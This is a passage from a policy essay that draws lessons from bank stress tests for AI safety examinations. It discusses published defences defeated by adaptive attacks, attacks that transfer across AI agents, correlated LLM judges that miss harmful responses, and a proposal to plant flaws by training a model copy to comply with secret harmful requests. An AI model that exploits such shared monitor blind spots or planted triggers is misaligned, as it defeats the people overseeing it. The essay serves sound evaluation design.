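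The problem of politically comfortable scenarios continued after the debt crisis. The European Court of Auditors' *EU-wide stress tests for banks* (2019) found that the 2018 scenario did not ensure a minimum severity for every country.

### Silicon Valley Bank: no test, and the wrong scenario

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023. Its customers were mostly technology companies and their investors, and it had put much of their money into long-term bonds when interest rates were very low. When rates rose steeply, the bonds lost value. On 8 March the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March and had asked for about $100 billion more by the next morning, when regulators closed the bank.

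Silicon Valley Bank had never taken the Fed's stress test when it collapsed, though people often cite the collapse as a failure of the test. The bank's assets had tripled in two years, from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion at the end of 2021. Under the rules for growing banks, its first test would have been in 2024.

An earlier test would probably not have helped, because interest rates fell in the Fed's severe scenarios for both 2022 and 2023. At the end of 2022 the bank had about $91 billion of bonds that it planned to hold to maturity. Their average duration was a little over six years, so they lost roughly 6% of their value, or $5.5 billion, for each percentage point that rates rose. If rates had fallen, the same bonds would have gained value, so the investments that ruined the bank could have improved its stress test results.

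Accounting rules would have hidden the danger even if the test had included rising rates. A bank can generally keep a bond in its accounts at its original cost if it intends to hold the bond to maturity. By the end of 2022, this bank's held-to-maturity bonds were worth $15 billion less than its accounts showed, and its total equity was $16 billion. The loss became urgent because depositors might leave and force the bank to sell the bonds, and the Fed's capital test did not include a run on deposits. To detect the danger, the Fed would have needed to test the bank sooner, with rising rates and a run on deposits in the same scenario.

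The FRONTIER Act's revenue and spending thresholds could create the first of these gaps in AI. A company growing as fast as Silicon Valley Bank did could release a very capable model before it reached those thresholds. A threshold based on what a model can do would cover the company earlier, but someone would have to run a small test on unexamined companies' models to apply it.

### When the results stop being news

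By the mid-2010s, a bank's result in the Fed's test had become easy to guess. *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (Glasserman and Tangirala, 2015) compared 18 banks' projected losses in successive tests and found a correlation of 0.99 between 2013 and 2014. A correlation of 1 would mean that one year's losses predicted the next year's perfectly.

That figure exaggerates the problem because it is in dollars, and a bank with a large credit-card business will have large projected card losses every year. Loss rates, which adjust for size, varied more. Their correlation between the two years was 0.98 for credit cards but only 0.46 for business loans and 0.41 for second mortgages. Some stability is also desirable, since loan books change slowly.

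Their comparison of two scenarios is harder to dismiss. In 2014 the Fed published results for an "adverse" and a "severely adverse" scenario. The second mostly scaled up the losses from the first, even though the scenarios had plenty of room to hurt different banks in different ways. Each set paths for 28 variables over nine quarters, or 252 numbers. For the average bank, loss rates on different kinds of loan in the adverse scenario accounted for 96% of the variation in the severely adverse one. Bank of America's loss rates rose by a little over 25% across loan types.

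Glasserman and Tangirala worry that banks will arrange their business to pass a familiar test and so create new risks that are harder to detect. They also expect that a costly test that produces few surprises will face pressure to be weakened.

An AI examiner could check for the same kind of repetition. If 20 systems rank in almost the same order on phishing requests as on other fraud requests, the examiner could cut one of the two sets sharply and use the time to test something different, such as hidden instructions in documents. It should keep a few items from the set it cuts, because the pattern may not hold for next year's systems.

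Barr argues that public comment makes the Fed's models stagnate. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026), he adds that the changes the Fed made for 2026 reduced the test's severity, and that it held back others that would have kept the test realistic. The banks reply that comment exposes errors, such as those in how the Fed projects trading revenue. They are right about errors in what a model already contains, but they have little reason to ask the Fed to test for a new risk that would raise their own capital requirements.

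OFHEO's experience supports Barr on that narrower point. Its model was public for seven years, but the two companies that benefited from it also had the best data for showing that it was out of date. Outside researchers could not get the companies' loan records at the time. So an examiner who relies on public comment to keep a test current also needs commenters who want it stricter, and has to give them enough data to make their case.

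### How AI tests go out of date

AI tests can go stale much faster than OFHEO's did, partly because developers train models on huge amounts of internet text. If test questions and answers are online, a model may learn them without anyone intending it to.

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems, shows the effect. Each problem is a real bug report from a public software project, and the project's fix is also online. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam asked models to name the file that contained the bug from the report alone, without the code. The best model was right 76% of the time, but no model exceeded 53% on projects outside the benchmark. Part of the gap may arise because the benchmark uses famous projects, which models would know well anyway. But in February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, after finding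 that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes and that many of the remaining problems had faulty grading.

Leaks can bias a safety examination in either direction. A model that has seen the prompts in training may look safer than it is on a test of whether it will refuse, while leaked answers make a model look more dangerous on a test of whether it can do something dangerous. An examiner who publishes both kinds of result can't assume that the errors cancel out.

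Tests also become less useful as models improve. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI, came out in March 2025, when leading models solved only a few per cent. By February 2026, a version of Google's Gemini 3 had reached 85%. The same month, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated the company's current tests of hacking ability.

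Saturation matters more for hacking tests than for puzzles. While models fail a hacking test, the examiner has some evidence that they can't do much damage. Once they all pass, the examiner can no longer tell a model that helps amateurs from one that could break into a power company, and needs a harder test before the next release. A yearly examination with a fixed set of tasks could be out of date before its second use.

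Safeguards become outdated in a similar way. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues defeated most of twelve published defences more than 90% of the time. The original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

### Four remedies and what they cost

An examiner can keep a test fresh by changing it, but every change makes this year's result harder to compare with last year's.

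| Remedy | What it helps to find | What it can still miss | Cost in comparability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate the test items | Systems tuned to old items | Whole categories that nobody included | Moderate, if some items stay |
| Run exploratory scenarios with no pass mark | New or politically awkward dangers | Anything the examiner can't imagine | High; each year stands alone |
| Work backwards from a failure | Combinations of weaknesses | Failures that nobody thinks to start from | High, between systems as well as years |
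| Give attackers open-ended time | Weaknesses that nobody planned to look for | Whatever this team is bad at | High, unless the team also attacks an old system |

**Rotating items.** The examiner replaces part of the attack set each year and keeps the rest so that results can be compared across years. The retained set must be large enough to measure change. If a system's attack success rate falls from 5% to 3% on 1,000 retained items, the fall is about 2.3 times its standard error, treating the two results as independent, so it is probably real. On 300 retained items, the same fall is only about 1.2 times its standard error and could easily be chance. Replacing 70% of a 1,000-item set would protect better against leaks, but the examiner could not tell whether an improvement of that size was real.

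Another way is to run the old and new sets side by side for one year, as statisticians do when they change the basket of goods in a price index. Suppose a developer's system scored 6% on the old set last year, and this year's system scores 4% on the old set and 9% on the new one. A reader who saw only the 6% and the 9% would think safety had got worse, even though the rate on identical attacks had fallen by a third. If next year's system scores 6% on the new set, the rate will have fallen by another third, and an index linking the two sets will have dropped from 100 to 44 over the two years.

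The linked index will tend to overstate developers' progress, because some of the fall on the old set may come from leaks or from repairs that stop only the attacks in that set. The link carries that error into every later year. The examiner also has to pay for two tests in each changeover year.

OFHEO left its model's parameters unchanged for seven years, and the old model stayed in force by default. This suggests giving every test item an expiry date when it enters the set, so that it lapses unless the examiner decides to keep it.

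Supervisors can use exploratory scenarios to examine a danger without grading anyone on it. The Bank of England tested banks and insurers against climate change in 2021 without a pass mark, and did not use the results to set capital requirements. In early 2023, before Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Fed had already planned to test the largest banks' trading books against a recession with high inflation. In 2024 it added scenarios in which deposits suddenly became more expensive and five large hedge funds failed. Neither Fed exercise affected capital requirements.

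Feldberg and Metrick (2019), in *Stress Tests and Policy*, favour this approach outside a crisis. They want severe scenarios that help supervisors learn about emerging risks, and they warn against forcing rapid changes in individual banks' capital. Without a pass mark, an examiner can also try a scenario supported by little evidence, because no firm will lose its licence or dividend if the scenario is mistaken.

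Firms might not take an ungraded test seriously. The ECB's confidential cyber test suggests that close supervision can get them to act anyway, but firms might make less effort for an AI examiner without supervisory power.

If the examiner tests a different danger each year, the results can't show a trend. Once an exploratory round shows that a danger matters, the examiner can make some comparison across years possible by moving it into the scored part of the test. The first year would then serve as a baseline, provided the examiner kept the method the same.

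A reverse stress test starts with a loss, rather than a scenario, and works backwards to what could cause it. In 2026 the ECB asked 110 banks to describe geopolitical events that would cut their capital ratios by at least three percentage points.

Silicon Valley Bank shows how this can find what a standard scenario misses. Its equity was $16 billion, and its long-term bonds lost roughly $5.5 billion for each point that rates rose, so a rise of about three points would wipe out its equity if it had to sell them. The next step is to ask what would force a sale. A run by depositors would, and most of them had balances far above the insured limit. Both steps work without a forecast that rates will rise, because it is enough to notice that a three-point rise would be fatal and has happened before.

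For an AI agent that pays a company's bills, the examiner might start from a harmful outcome, such as a $1 million payment to a criminal. The agent would have to read a false invoice, accept it as genuine, have authority to pay that much and face no human check. The examiner can test each step and then the whole chain. An agent that is mediocre at detecting false invoices but has a firm payment limit may be safer than one that detects more of them but has no limit. An ordinary attack success rate would not show this difference.

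The chain of events that follows a starting failure will differ between a chatbot, a coding agent and a payment agent, so their results shouldn't be ranked together. Results are also hard to compare over time, because adding a payment limit changes the chain. The examiner can at least keep the same list of starting failures and report each year which ones it produced. If the examiner lets the developer choose the failures, as the ECB let banks choose the events, it learns something about the developer's judgement but loses that year-to-year comparison.

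**Open-ended attack time.** In the last approach, the examiner gives skilled people access to the system and lets them look for anything harmful. This is the only one of the four approaches that doesn't require somebody to list the danger first, but it is also the hardest to repeat. If a team needs 10 hours to find a serious breach one year and 30 the next, the system may have improved, or the team may have lost its best attacker.

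Keeping the hours and access the same helps a little, but it helps more to have this year's team also attack a stored copy of last year's system, as in a retest after release. If each system is breached only once or twice, luck can easily produce a large gap between their results, so the examiner would need several teams working separately.

Open-ended work can also supply material for the rest of the test. When a team finds a new kind of breach, the examiner can write fifty variations on it and add them to next year's rotating set for every developer. The developer whose system was breached will have a year's head start on repairing the weakness unless the examiner warns all the developers at the same time.

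## Avoiding dependence on one examiner's model

However broad a test is, the examiner's model will contain errors, and a mandatory test can spread them to every firm that has to pass it. Bernanke (2013), in *Stress Testing Banks*, called this danger a "model monoculture" when explaining why the Fed, which he then chaired, did not publish its models in full. He argued that if it did, banks would see less point in maintaining their own models and might adopt the Fed's to pass the test more easily. Because every model has blind spots, an industry that relied on one could suffer "a single, common failure".

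Banks can share the Fed's errors in two ways. If a bank copies the Fed's model, it loses a second opinion that might have revealed a mistake. It may also keep its own model but still buy whatever the Fed's model rates as safe, because the Fed's result determines how much capital it has to hold. Suppose the Fed projects losses of 2% on a type of property loan that will really lose 6%. Ten banks with different models would probably make different mistakes, and some would avoid the loans. If all ten follow the Fed, they will run short of capital and try to sell the same loans in the same quarter.

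### How an imperfect test makes banks alike

*Stress tests and model monoculture* (Rhee and Dogra, 2024) presents a theory in which banks can become alike without copying anything. An early draft, *Optimal Stress Tests and Diversification* (Dogra and Rhee, 2017), sets out the mathematics.

The draft assumes that one of two crises will happen, and that the regulator understands only one of them. For example, the regulator might understand a recession in which interest rates fall, but not a steep rise in rates. "Mainstream" banks hold assets that would do well in the crisis the regulator understands, "diversifying" banks hold assets that would do well in the other, and "bad" banks would do badly in both. The country needs some mainstream banks and some diversifying ones. Investors can't tell the three types apart. The regulator can recognise only the mainstream banks, so the diversifying banks,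 although healthy, fail the test alongside the bad ones.

Investors value a bank more highly if few others would pay out in the same crisis. In the draft's main case:

value of a healthy bank = chance of the crisis it suits ÷ share of healthy banks that suit it

Suppose there are 100 healthy banks, 77 mainstream and 23 diversifying, and the crisis that the regulator understands has a 70% chance. A mainstream bank is worth 0.7 ÷ 0.77 = 0.91, a diversifying bank is worth 0.3 ÷ 0.23 = 1.30, and a bad bank is worth nothing. Each bank must borrow 0.6 to finish its investments. Investors will fund every bank in a group only if its banks are worth at least 0.6 on average.

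| Bad banks per 100 healthy ones | Average bank, nothing published | Bank that passed | Average bank that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.07 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| 50 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.24 |

With 5 bad banks, a bank that fails the stress test has very probably diversified, so investors will lend to it more cheaply than to a bank that passed. Publishing the results then encourages banks to diversify. With 20 bad banks, every bank can borrow whether or not the regulator publishes the results, but publishing them makes borrowing more expensive for the banks that failed, so the only effect is to discourage diversification.

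With 50 bad banks, publication stops investors from funding some of the bad banks, but also some of the diversifying ones. With 100, investors won't fund every bank even if nothing is published, because the average bank is worth less than it needs to borrow. In that case, publication at least gets the mainstream banks funded.

Dogra and Rhee conclude that the regulator should publish when there are very few or very many bad banks, and stay silent in between. With the numbers above, the lower limit is 10 bad banks per 100 healthy ones. The upper limit depends on how likely each number of bad banks is.

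The regulator also has to commit to this policy before banks invest. Once they have invested, publishing does no harm in this model, so a regulator who decided each year would always publish. Banks would expect that, and fewer would diversify.

The draft also finds that a less accurate test can be better. If the test wrongly passed 30 of the 50 bad banks in the table's third row, a bank that passed would be worth 0.65 on average and one that failed 0.70, so every healthy bank could borrow. Few people would accept an AI examiner deliberately clearing some dangerous systems to spare a few unusual safe ones. The problem arises because the regulator cannot recognise a diversifying bank, and a second test built around the other crisis would address that more directly than publishing no results.

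An AI developer can face the same pressure. If an examination counts only how often payment agents fall for false invoices, a developer that relies on a strict payment limit may score poorly and lose customers. It will then probably move its engineers from limits to fraud detection, as its competitors have already done. One trick that evades the usual detection methods could then work against every agent on the market.

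### Whether banks copied the Fed

In 2015, large banks had to run the Fed's stress scenario through their own models and publish the results, so outsiders could compare them with the Fed's. Banks had a reason to imitate the Fed's results, because those results affected whether they could pay dividends. Some commentators thought this incentive was strong, according to *Are BHC and Federal Reserve Stress Test Results Converging?* (2015), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog.

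Gutierrez Gallardo, Schuermann and Duane (2016), in *Stress testing convergence*, did this for 18 banks:

| Projected loan losses over nine quarters | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed's models | 7.5% | 6.8% | 6.0% |
| Banks' own models | 5.3% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| Gap (percentage points) | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

The gap between the Fed's loss projections and the banks' own narrowed by more than a third, but mostly because the Fed's figures fell. The banks' figures also fell, although they should have risen towards the Fed's if banks had simply been copying it. The change also varied by type of loan. The gap shrank from 3.3 points to 0.9 on ordinary mortgages but grew from 3.6 to 4.6 on commercial property. On credit cards, the banks ended up projecting slightly higher losses than the Fed.

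Gutierrez Gallardo and colleagues offer weak evidence that banks copied the Fed. They think banks' models were adapting to the Fed's, but they consider better loans the most likely reason for the fall in projected losses, and they warn that the differences may not be statistically significant. Even a clear convergence would be hard to interpret, since two models can also converge because both are becoming more accurate.

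The comparison is hard to extend to recent years. According to *DFAST monoculture is its own test*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, only the eight most important US banks have had to run their own tests every year since the 2019 reforms. Some other large banks run them every two years, and most no longer have to. The Fed has therefore published its models when outsiders have few results from banks' own models to compare with them.

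### Whether banks' risks became more alike

There is better evidence that banks came to hold similar assets. Bräuning and Fillat (2025), in *The Impact of Regulatory Stress Tests on Banks' Portfolio Similarity*, found that the largest American banks' portfolios had grown more alike since testing began in 2012. The banks had cut back on loans that produced large losses in the tests. The same economists' earlier paper, *Stress Testing Effects on Portfolio Similarities Among Large US Banks*, found that banks with poor results tended to become more like the others. *The Impact of Regulatory Stress Tests on Bank Lending* reports that these banks moved towards the portfolios of banks that had done well.

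Each bank's lending became more diversified, but the banks all diversified in the same way. Suppose one bank lends only to oil companies and another only to property developers, and an oil slump wipes out 40% of the value of oil loans. The oil bank fails and the property bank is unharmed. If each had lent half its money to each industry, both would have lost 20%. With enough capital to absorb a 25% loss, both would have survived. With only enough for 15%, both would have failed. Diversifying in the same way therefore protects banks against moderate losses but makes it more likely that they will all fail together in a severe crisis.

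Gandhi and Purnanandam (2021), in *United They Fall*, measured how closely pairs of banks' share prices moved together after removing the part of each bank's movement that followed the whole market. The average correlation was at most 0.10 from 1987 to 2008, and between 0.10 and 0.15 from 2009 to 2013. By the end of 2019 it had reached about 0.40, well above its level during the financial crisis.

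When they compared tested banks with untested ones, they could attribute an increase of only 0.08 to 0.10 to the tests, about a third of the rise since 2013. Other new rules for large banks in those years may account for some of that third. But banks that failed a test moved more closely with the other tested banks afterwards, which a rule that applied to every large bank would not explain.

The researchers constructed a measure of bank risk unrelated to several of the main variables in the Fed's scenarios. Their most worrying result is that tested banks became more exposed to this risk than untested banks did. A monoculture should produce this result, because a bank that wants to take risk without failing the test has to take risks the test doesn't measure.

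In Europe, by contrast, Barbieri and colleagues found that banks' portfolios became less alike around the EU-wide tests. European banks use their own models, so they have less reason to prefer the same assets, and weak banks may have found different ways to improve their figures. But that study covered the months around a test, while the American studies cover years, so the findings may not conflict.

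### Why secrecy may not prevent a monoculture

Bernanke treated keeping the model secret as a protection against monoculture. Critics reply that a compulsory model causes monoculture even if it is secret, because banks respond to the results. For example, a bank that sees high projected losses on its commercial property loans year after year can cut those loans.

The timing supports the critics. Banks' share prices and portfolios grew more alike in the 2010s, when the Fed described most of its models only in broad terms. Share prices also became more correlated among mid-sized banks that ran the tests themselves. Those banks did not have to satisfy the Fed's model, so a shared scenario may have been enough to make them more alike.

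Til Schuermann, who helped design the 2009 test at the New York Fed, made the case early, in a newspaper article headed "The Fed's stress tests add risk to the financial system", published a few weeks before Bernanke's speech. In their 2016 paper, he and his colleagues argue that if every bank sets its capital by the Fed's projections, a flaw in the Fed's models could leave the whole industry short of capital at once. Banks' own models provide some variety, but not enough if the Fed's figure takes precedence. They recommend that banks invest more in independent models. Schuermann and one of his colleagues worked at Oliver Wyman, a financial consultancy that could expect to benefit from that advice.

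They also found that some banks were holding very little capital beyond what the test required. In 2015 the tightest measure for investment banks was only 0.2 percentage points above the minimum. Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan had guessed the Fed's results wrong that year and had to use a second chance to reduce their planned payouts, so the small margin doesn't show that banks had learned to predict the Fed's secret model.

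Using one model for everybody causes a related problem, whether or not the model is secret. Glasserman and Li (2022), in *Should Bank Stress Tests Be Fair?*, note that the Fed applies the same models to very different banks as a matter of policy, and that some banks say the models don't suit their business. If those banks are right, they have a reason to become more like the average bank, which the model fits best.

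Secrecy alone probably did not prevent a monoculture. Publishing the Fed's equations could still make one worse, since banks can now calculate which assets fare best under them. Nobody has measured that effect yet.

### Three ways for AI examinations to share errors

Developers training against the same examination is the closest AI equivalent to banks buying the same assets. If they all train on the examiner's old attack sets, their systems will learn to refuse the same things and may keep the same gaps. In the 2025 competition to break 22 AI agents, attacks that worked on one model often worked on others. A criminal who finds a shared gap can use it against many companies' customers at once.

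Examiners can also share errors without any involvement from developers. Many start from the same public attack sets because building a new one is expensive. If none of those sets contains attacks in Zulu, five examiners may all report that a chatbot is safe without having tried Zulu. Their agreement would then be no evidence that the chatbot is safe against attacks in that language.

Shared automated judges cause a different kind of miss, in which an attack succeeds but the language model grading the response marks it as safe. For example, the judge may fail to recognise a dangerous chemical under an old trade name. Five examiners who use the same judge can all make this mistake every time, even if their attack sets are completely separate. An examiner who wants a second opinion should change both the judge and the attack set, since a new judge alone won't reveal attacks that nobody tried.

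### How similar AI models' mistakes are

Using a different company's model as the second judge helps less than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among the three wrong answers to a four-choice question would agree 33% of the time.

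Models from the same company tended to make similar mistakes. The larger and more accurate models also made similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them to different designs. An examiner will want the most accurate judges available, and may therefore end up with judges that make similar mistakes even if they come from different companies.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) measured how much models' mistakes overlapped, and found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own. A developer whose system resembles the judge could therefore get a better result than it deserves without trying to. The paper also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Models have improved a great deal since, so the overlap may now be larger.

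Gorecki and Hardt are more optimistic in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*. They tested 50 language models and found that the similarity between them was only partial, and that varying the prompts produced some diversity. An examiner could therefore make its judges slightly more independent, with little extra work, by wording each judge's instructions differently.

None of these studies measures how often two judges miss the same breach, which is the figure an examiner most needs. Two models can give the same wrong answers in a quiz without overlooking the same dangerous responses. The examiner can measure how often both judges miss a breach by having them grade several hundred responses that human experts have already graded.

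### Two examiners who each miss a fifth of the flaws

How much a second examiner helps depends on how far its misses overlap with the first one's. Suppose each misses 20% of a system's flaws. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss a given flaw is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If their misses are correlated:

chance that both miss = 0.2² + correlation × 0.2 × 0.8

If two examiners each miss 20% of flaws and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they both miss the same 12% of flaws (0.04 + 0.08). Adding the second examiner therefore cuts the share of missed flaws from 20% to 12%, half the improvement an independent examiner would give.

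Hiring more examiners doesn't solve the problem. In a simple model with a correlation of 0.5, the examiners either all find or all miss each flaw in one half of the set, because they use the same tools, and they work independently on the other half.

| Number of examiners | Flaws that all miss, if independent | Flaws that all miss, with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 12% |
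| 3 | 0.8% | 10.4% |
| 10 | Almost none | 10% |

The third examiner adds very little, and no number of similar examiners can get below 10%. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists, reach a similar result for AI agents in finance. When many agents run on the same underlying model, part of the risk remains however many agents there are. They conclude that regulators should limit dependence on any single model in advance, because monitoring can't remove the shared risk afterwards. Their paper is theoretical and its numbers are illustrative, but the same logic applies to judges and attack sets.

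Shared blind spots are also hard to notice. A standard way to estimate how many flaws two examiners have missed is the method biologists use to count fish. If a system has 100 flaws and two independent examiners find 80 each, they will have about 64 in common, which gives an estimated total of 80 × 80 ÷ 64 = 100. If their findings have a correlation of 0.5, they will have 72 in common, and the estimate falls to about 89. Between them they have found 88 flaws, so they would conclude that about one remains, when there are 12.

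A third party could estimate how often two examiners miss the same flaws by planting some. It could train a copy of a model to comply with certain harmful requests, keep the list of requests secret, and ask both examiners to test the copy. Comparing which planted flaws each examiner missed gives a direct estimate of the overlap, without assuming that the examiners are independent. The estimate will be rough because planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

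### Getting second opinions without losing comparability

If one examiner tests every system in the same way, readers can compare the results, but every result contains the same errors. The alternatives reduce those errors by different amounts, but variety makes results harder to compare.

| Arrangement | What it adds | Errors that remain shared | Can readers compare systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One examiner for every system | Nothing | All of the examiner's | Yes |
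| Several examiners, same attacks and judge | Different people to check the work | Gaps in the attack set and the judge's mistakes | Mostly |
| Several examiners, separate attack sets and judges | Attacks that one team would not think of | Habits common to the whole profession | Only if each examiner tests every system |
| Required in-house testing | Inside knowledge of the system | Anything developers copy from the examiner | No |

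Under bills like the FRONTIER Act, each developer hires its own verifier. This could leave every system without a second opinion and prevent readers from comparing the results. If the verifiers all used the same public attack sets and the same judge, they would also share errors.

It is better for each examiner to test every system. Suppose examiner A gets attack success rates of 4% on one system and 8% on another, while examiner B, whose attacks are stronger, gets 10% and 20%. They disagree about the level but agree that the second system is twice as easy to attack. If A had tested only the first system and B only the second, the published rates would have been 4% and 20%, making the second system look five times as easy to attack.

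Testing everything twice costs about twice as much. A cheaper compromise is for one examiner to run a common core of attacks on every system and publish the scores for comparison, while a second examiner tests every system on a smaller scale with its own attack set and judge. The second examiner's main job is to find what the core misses, so it should publish its results separately. An average of the two examiners' scores would depend on how many attacks each happened to make.

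With two judges, people should read every response on which the judges disagree, but that won't catch the mistakes both judges make. Suppose 500 of 10,000 responses are real breaches, neither judge raises false alarms, and each misses 20% of the breaches, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses. The judges will disagree on 80 breaches, which human readers can recover, and both will miss another 60, which will be among the 9,560 responses they both marked safe. A random sample of 400 of those would contain only two or three missed breaches on average, enough to show that a problem exists but not to measure it well. The examiner would learn more by concentrating on the kinds of response that the judges missed in the planted-flaw test.

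Bernanke valued banks' own tests because differences between their results and the Fed's could reveal something about both. An AI examiner can use a developer's in-house tests as a similar second opinion, but only if the developer reached its findings independently. In 2011 William Dudley, then president of the New York Fed, compared a supervisor who dictates every step to a parent who solves each homework problem and "never discovers whether the child can do the work on her own".

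An AI examiner who collects developers' findings before an examination should therefore let the developers choose their methods. The examiner could then publish, for each system, the number of serious flaws that only the developer found and the number that only the examiner found. If both numbers fall every year, the systems may be getting safer, or the developers may have started running the examiner's test in-house. The second examiner can help to distinguish these explanations, because if its attacks still find serious flaws that neither the developer nor the first examiner reported, the developers have probably copied the test, including its blind spots.

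## Setting the consequences of a poor result

Once examiners agree that a system has a serious flaw, someone has to decide what its developer must do about it. Bank supervisors have responded to poor stress test results in four quite different ways, none of which involves closing the bank.

| Test | Consequence of a poor result | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| US, 2009 | Raise capital within six months, or take it from the Treasury | One calculation of each bank's shortfall |
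| US, 2011 to 2020 | The Fed could reject planned dividends and buybacks | Numbers or the Fed's judgement |
| US, since 2020 | A larger capital buffer | A formula |
| EU-wide tests, since 2016 | More capital guidance | Supervisors' judgement, after a wider review |

In March 2014 the Fed rejected five banks' capital plans. Zions' projected capital fell below the minimum. Citigroup's did not, but the Fed thought the bank was poor at projecting losses in parts of its foreign business and made it keep its quarterly dividend at one cent a share. Barr says banks called such verdicts subjective.

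The formula that replaced the veto in 2020 does not include the Fed's judgment of a bank's planning. Barr now thinks this was a loss, because the Fed has less freedom to allow for an unusual business when it decides how much capital is enough. The change also made the test easier by counting only four quarters of dividends in the buffer. Banking Dive reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that large banks no longer had to set aside capital for nine quarters of planned dividends and buybacks.

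An automatic consequence can still be severe. In the Federal Reserve's list for June 2026, buffers range from 2.5%, at 14 of the 33 banks, to 11.5% at DB USA, part of Deutsche Bank. A bank whose capital drops below its total requirement faces limits on payouts to shareholders and on discretionary bonuses (Federal Reserve, 2025), so executives have some of their own money at stake.

The EU-wide test had a pass mark of 5.5% in 2014 and has had none since 2016. The ECB now sorts banks into four bands by how far their capital falls in the test. Each band has a range of possible capital guidance, and supervisors choose a figure after looking at the rest of the bank. A bank that drops below its guidance has to explain itself to supervisors but faces no automatic limit on dividends.

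### Why an examiner needs a remedy

Judge argues that supervisors could be rigorous in 2009 because Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion, which it could use for any bank that failed to raise capital privately. Without that money, an honest result might have started a run on a bank that nobody could rescue.

The money for repairs made rigour possible but didn't guarantee it. According to Barr, taxpayers had already put nearly $190 billion into 18 of the 19 institutions by the time the results came out. This could have made the government less rigorous, since an investor has a reason to make its investments look good.

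Judge's argument also implies that an examiner who can't fix the problems it finds has a reason to be lenient. The European test of 2010 is consistent with this. Indebted governments would have had to find the money for any failing banks, and supervisors reported a combined shortfall of only €3.5 billion. But those governments also had political reasons to rule out a default, so the case can't show how much the lack of a rescue fund mattered.

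A government can quickly cover a bank's capital shortfall with public money, but no amount of money guarantees that engineers will quickly repair an AI system. The nearest substitute available to an AI examiner is a fallback version of the system. If developers have to keep the previous version ready to run, the examiner can order a return to it, and the hospitals and payroll departments that rely on the product can keep working. Before ordering the return, the examiner should check that the previous version resists the same attacks better.

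A fallback also makes the threat of a penalty more believable, and a milder penalty can deter developers more if the examiner is more willing to impose it. Suppose the examiner's only sanction is a ban that would cost the developer $1 billion. Because a ban would also cut off millions of customers, the examiner would impose it in perhaps 1% of serious cases, so the developer's expected cost is $10 million. Returning to the previous version might cost the developer only $50 million, but if the examiner is willing to order it in 80% of serious cases, the expected cost is $40 million.

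### How the stakes change the test

The more a result costs a firm, the more the firm will spend to change it. For a bank with $400 billion of risk-weighted assets, adding one percentage point to the buffer requires $4 billion of capital. If shareholders' money costs the bank five cents a year more per dollar than borrowing, that point costs $200 million a year. The bank would willingly pay $50 million for a hedge that removes the extra point, even if the hedge were useless in a real recession. If supervisors used the result only as background for a conversation, the same hedge would be much harder to justify.

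High stakes also create pressure for predictability, and some of that pressure is reasonable. The Federal Reserve's 2025 proposal on averaging, *Modifications to the Capital Plan Rule and Stress Capital Buffer Requirement*, explains that a bank facing a sudden increase in its capital requirement may have to sell shares at a bad moment or cut its lending. The head of the Bank Policy Institute told Global Finance that he hoped the revised test would bring "more certainty". Warren answers that "Certainty is the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide."

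In 2026 the Fed froze banks' stress capital buffers until 2027, so the 2026 stress test would not change their capital requirements in the meantime. The Fed had published its draft scenarios in October 2025, more than two months before the 31 December snapshot of banks' portfolios, which gave banks time to rearrange their securities to suit the scenarios. In *Statement on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, Fed governor Lisa Cook (2026) called this "a window to change their answers". She supported the freeze partly because a bank gains little by improving a result that doesn't affect its capital requirement.

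Bowman gave a different reason for the freeze in the Federal Reserve's announcement, saying it would let the Fed use public comments to correct its models before it calculated new buffers. Barr dissented because he wanted requirements to reflect the banks' current risks, not "outdated levels".

First Citizens' capital ratio fell by 4.5 percentage points in the 2026 test, which would normally have given it a buffer of at least 4.5%. Because the bank had never received a buffer based on a test, the freeze on buffers left it at the 2.5% floor. For many other banks, the freeze probably kept buffers higher than the new test would have set them. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the banks' combined capital fell less than in any test since 2020.

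### Averaging two years of results

From 2028 the Fed will base the buffer on a bank's two most recent tests:

buffer = average of the two falls in the capital ratio + four quarters of planned dividends, with a floor of 2.5%

If a bank's ratio falls by 3.2 points in one test and 4.0 in the next, the average fall is 3.6 points. Adding dividends worth 0.5% gives a buffer of 4.1%, compared with 4.5% under the old rule. The Fed leaves dividends out of the average because a bank can change them after it sees its result. It also applies the floor last, so a fall of one point counts as one point in the average.

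If a bank's results varied randomly around a steady level, averaging two years of results would halve the typical change from year to year. In its proposal, using tests from 2019 to 2024, the Federal Reserve estimated a reduction of 44% for the eight most important banks but only 17% overall. The floor may explain part of the gap, since a bank that stays at 2.5% has no changes to smooth. Bao reports that the Fed expects the final rules to reduce year-to-year changes by about half. The Fed considered averaging three years but decided this would keep old risks in the figure for too long. A bank that had sold a portfolio two years earlier would still be holding capital against it.

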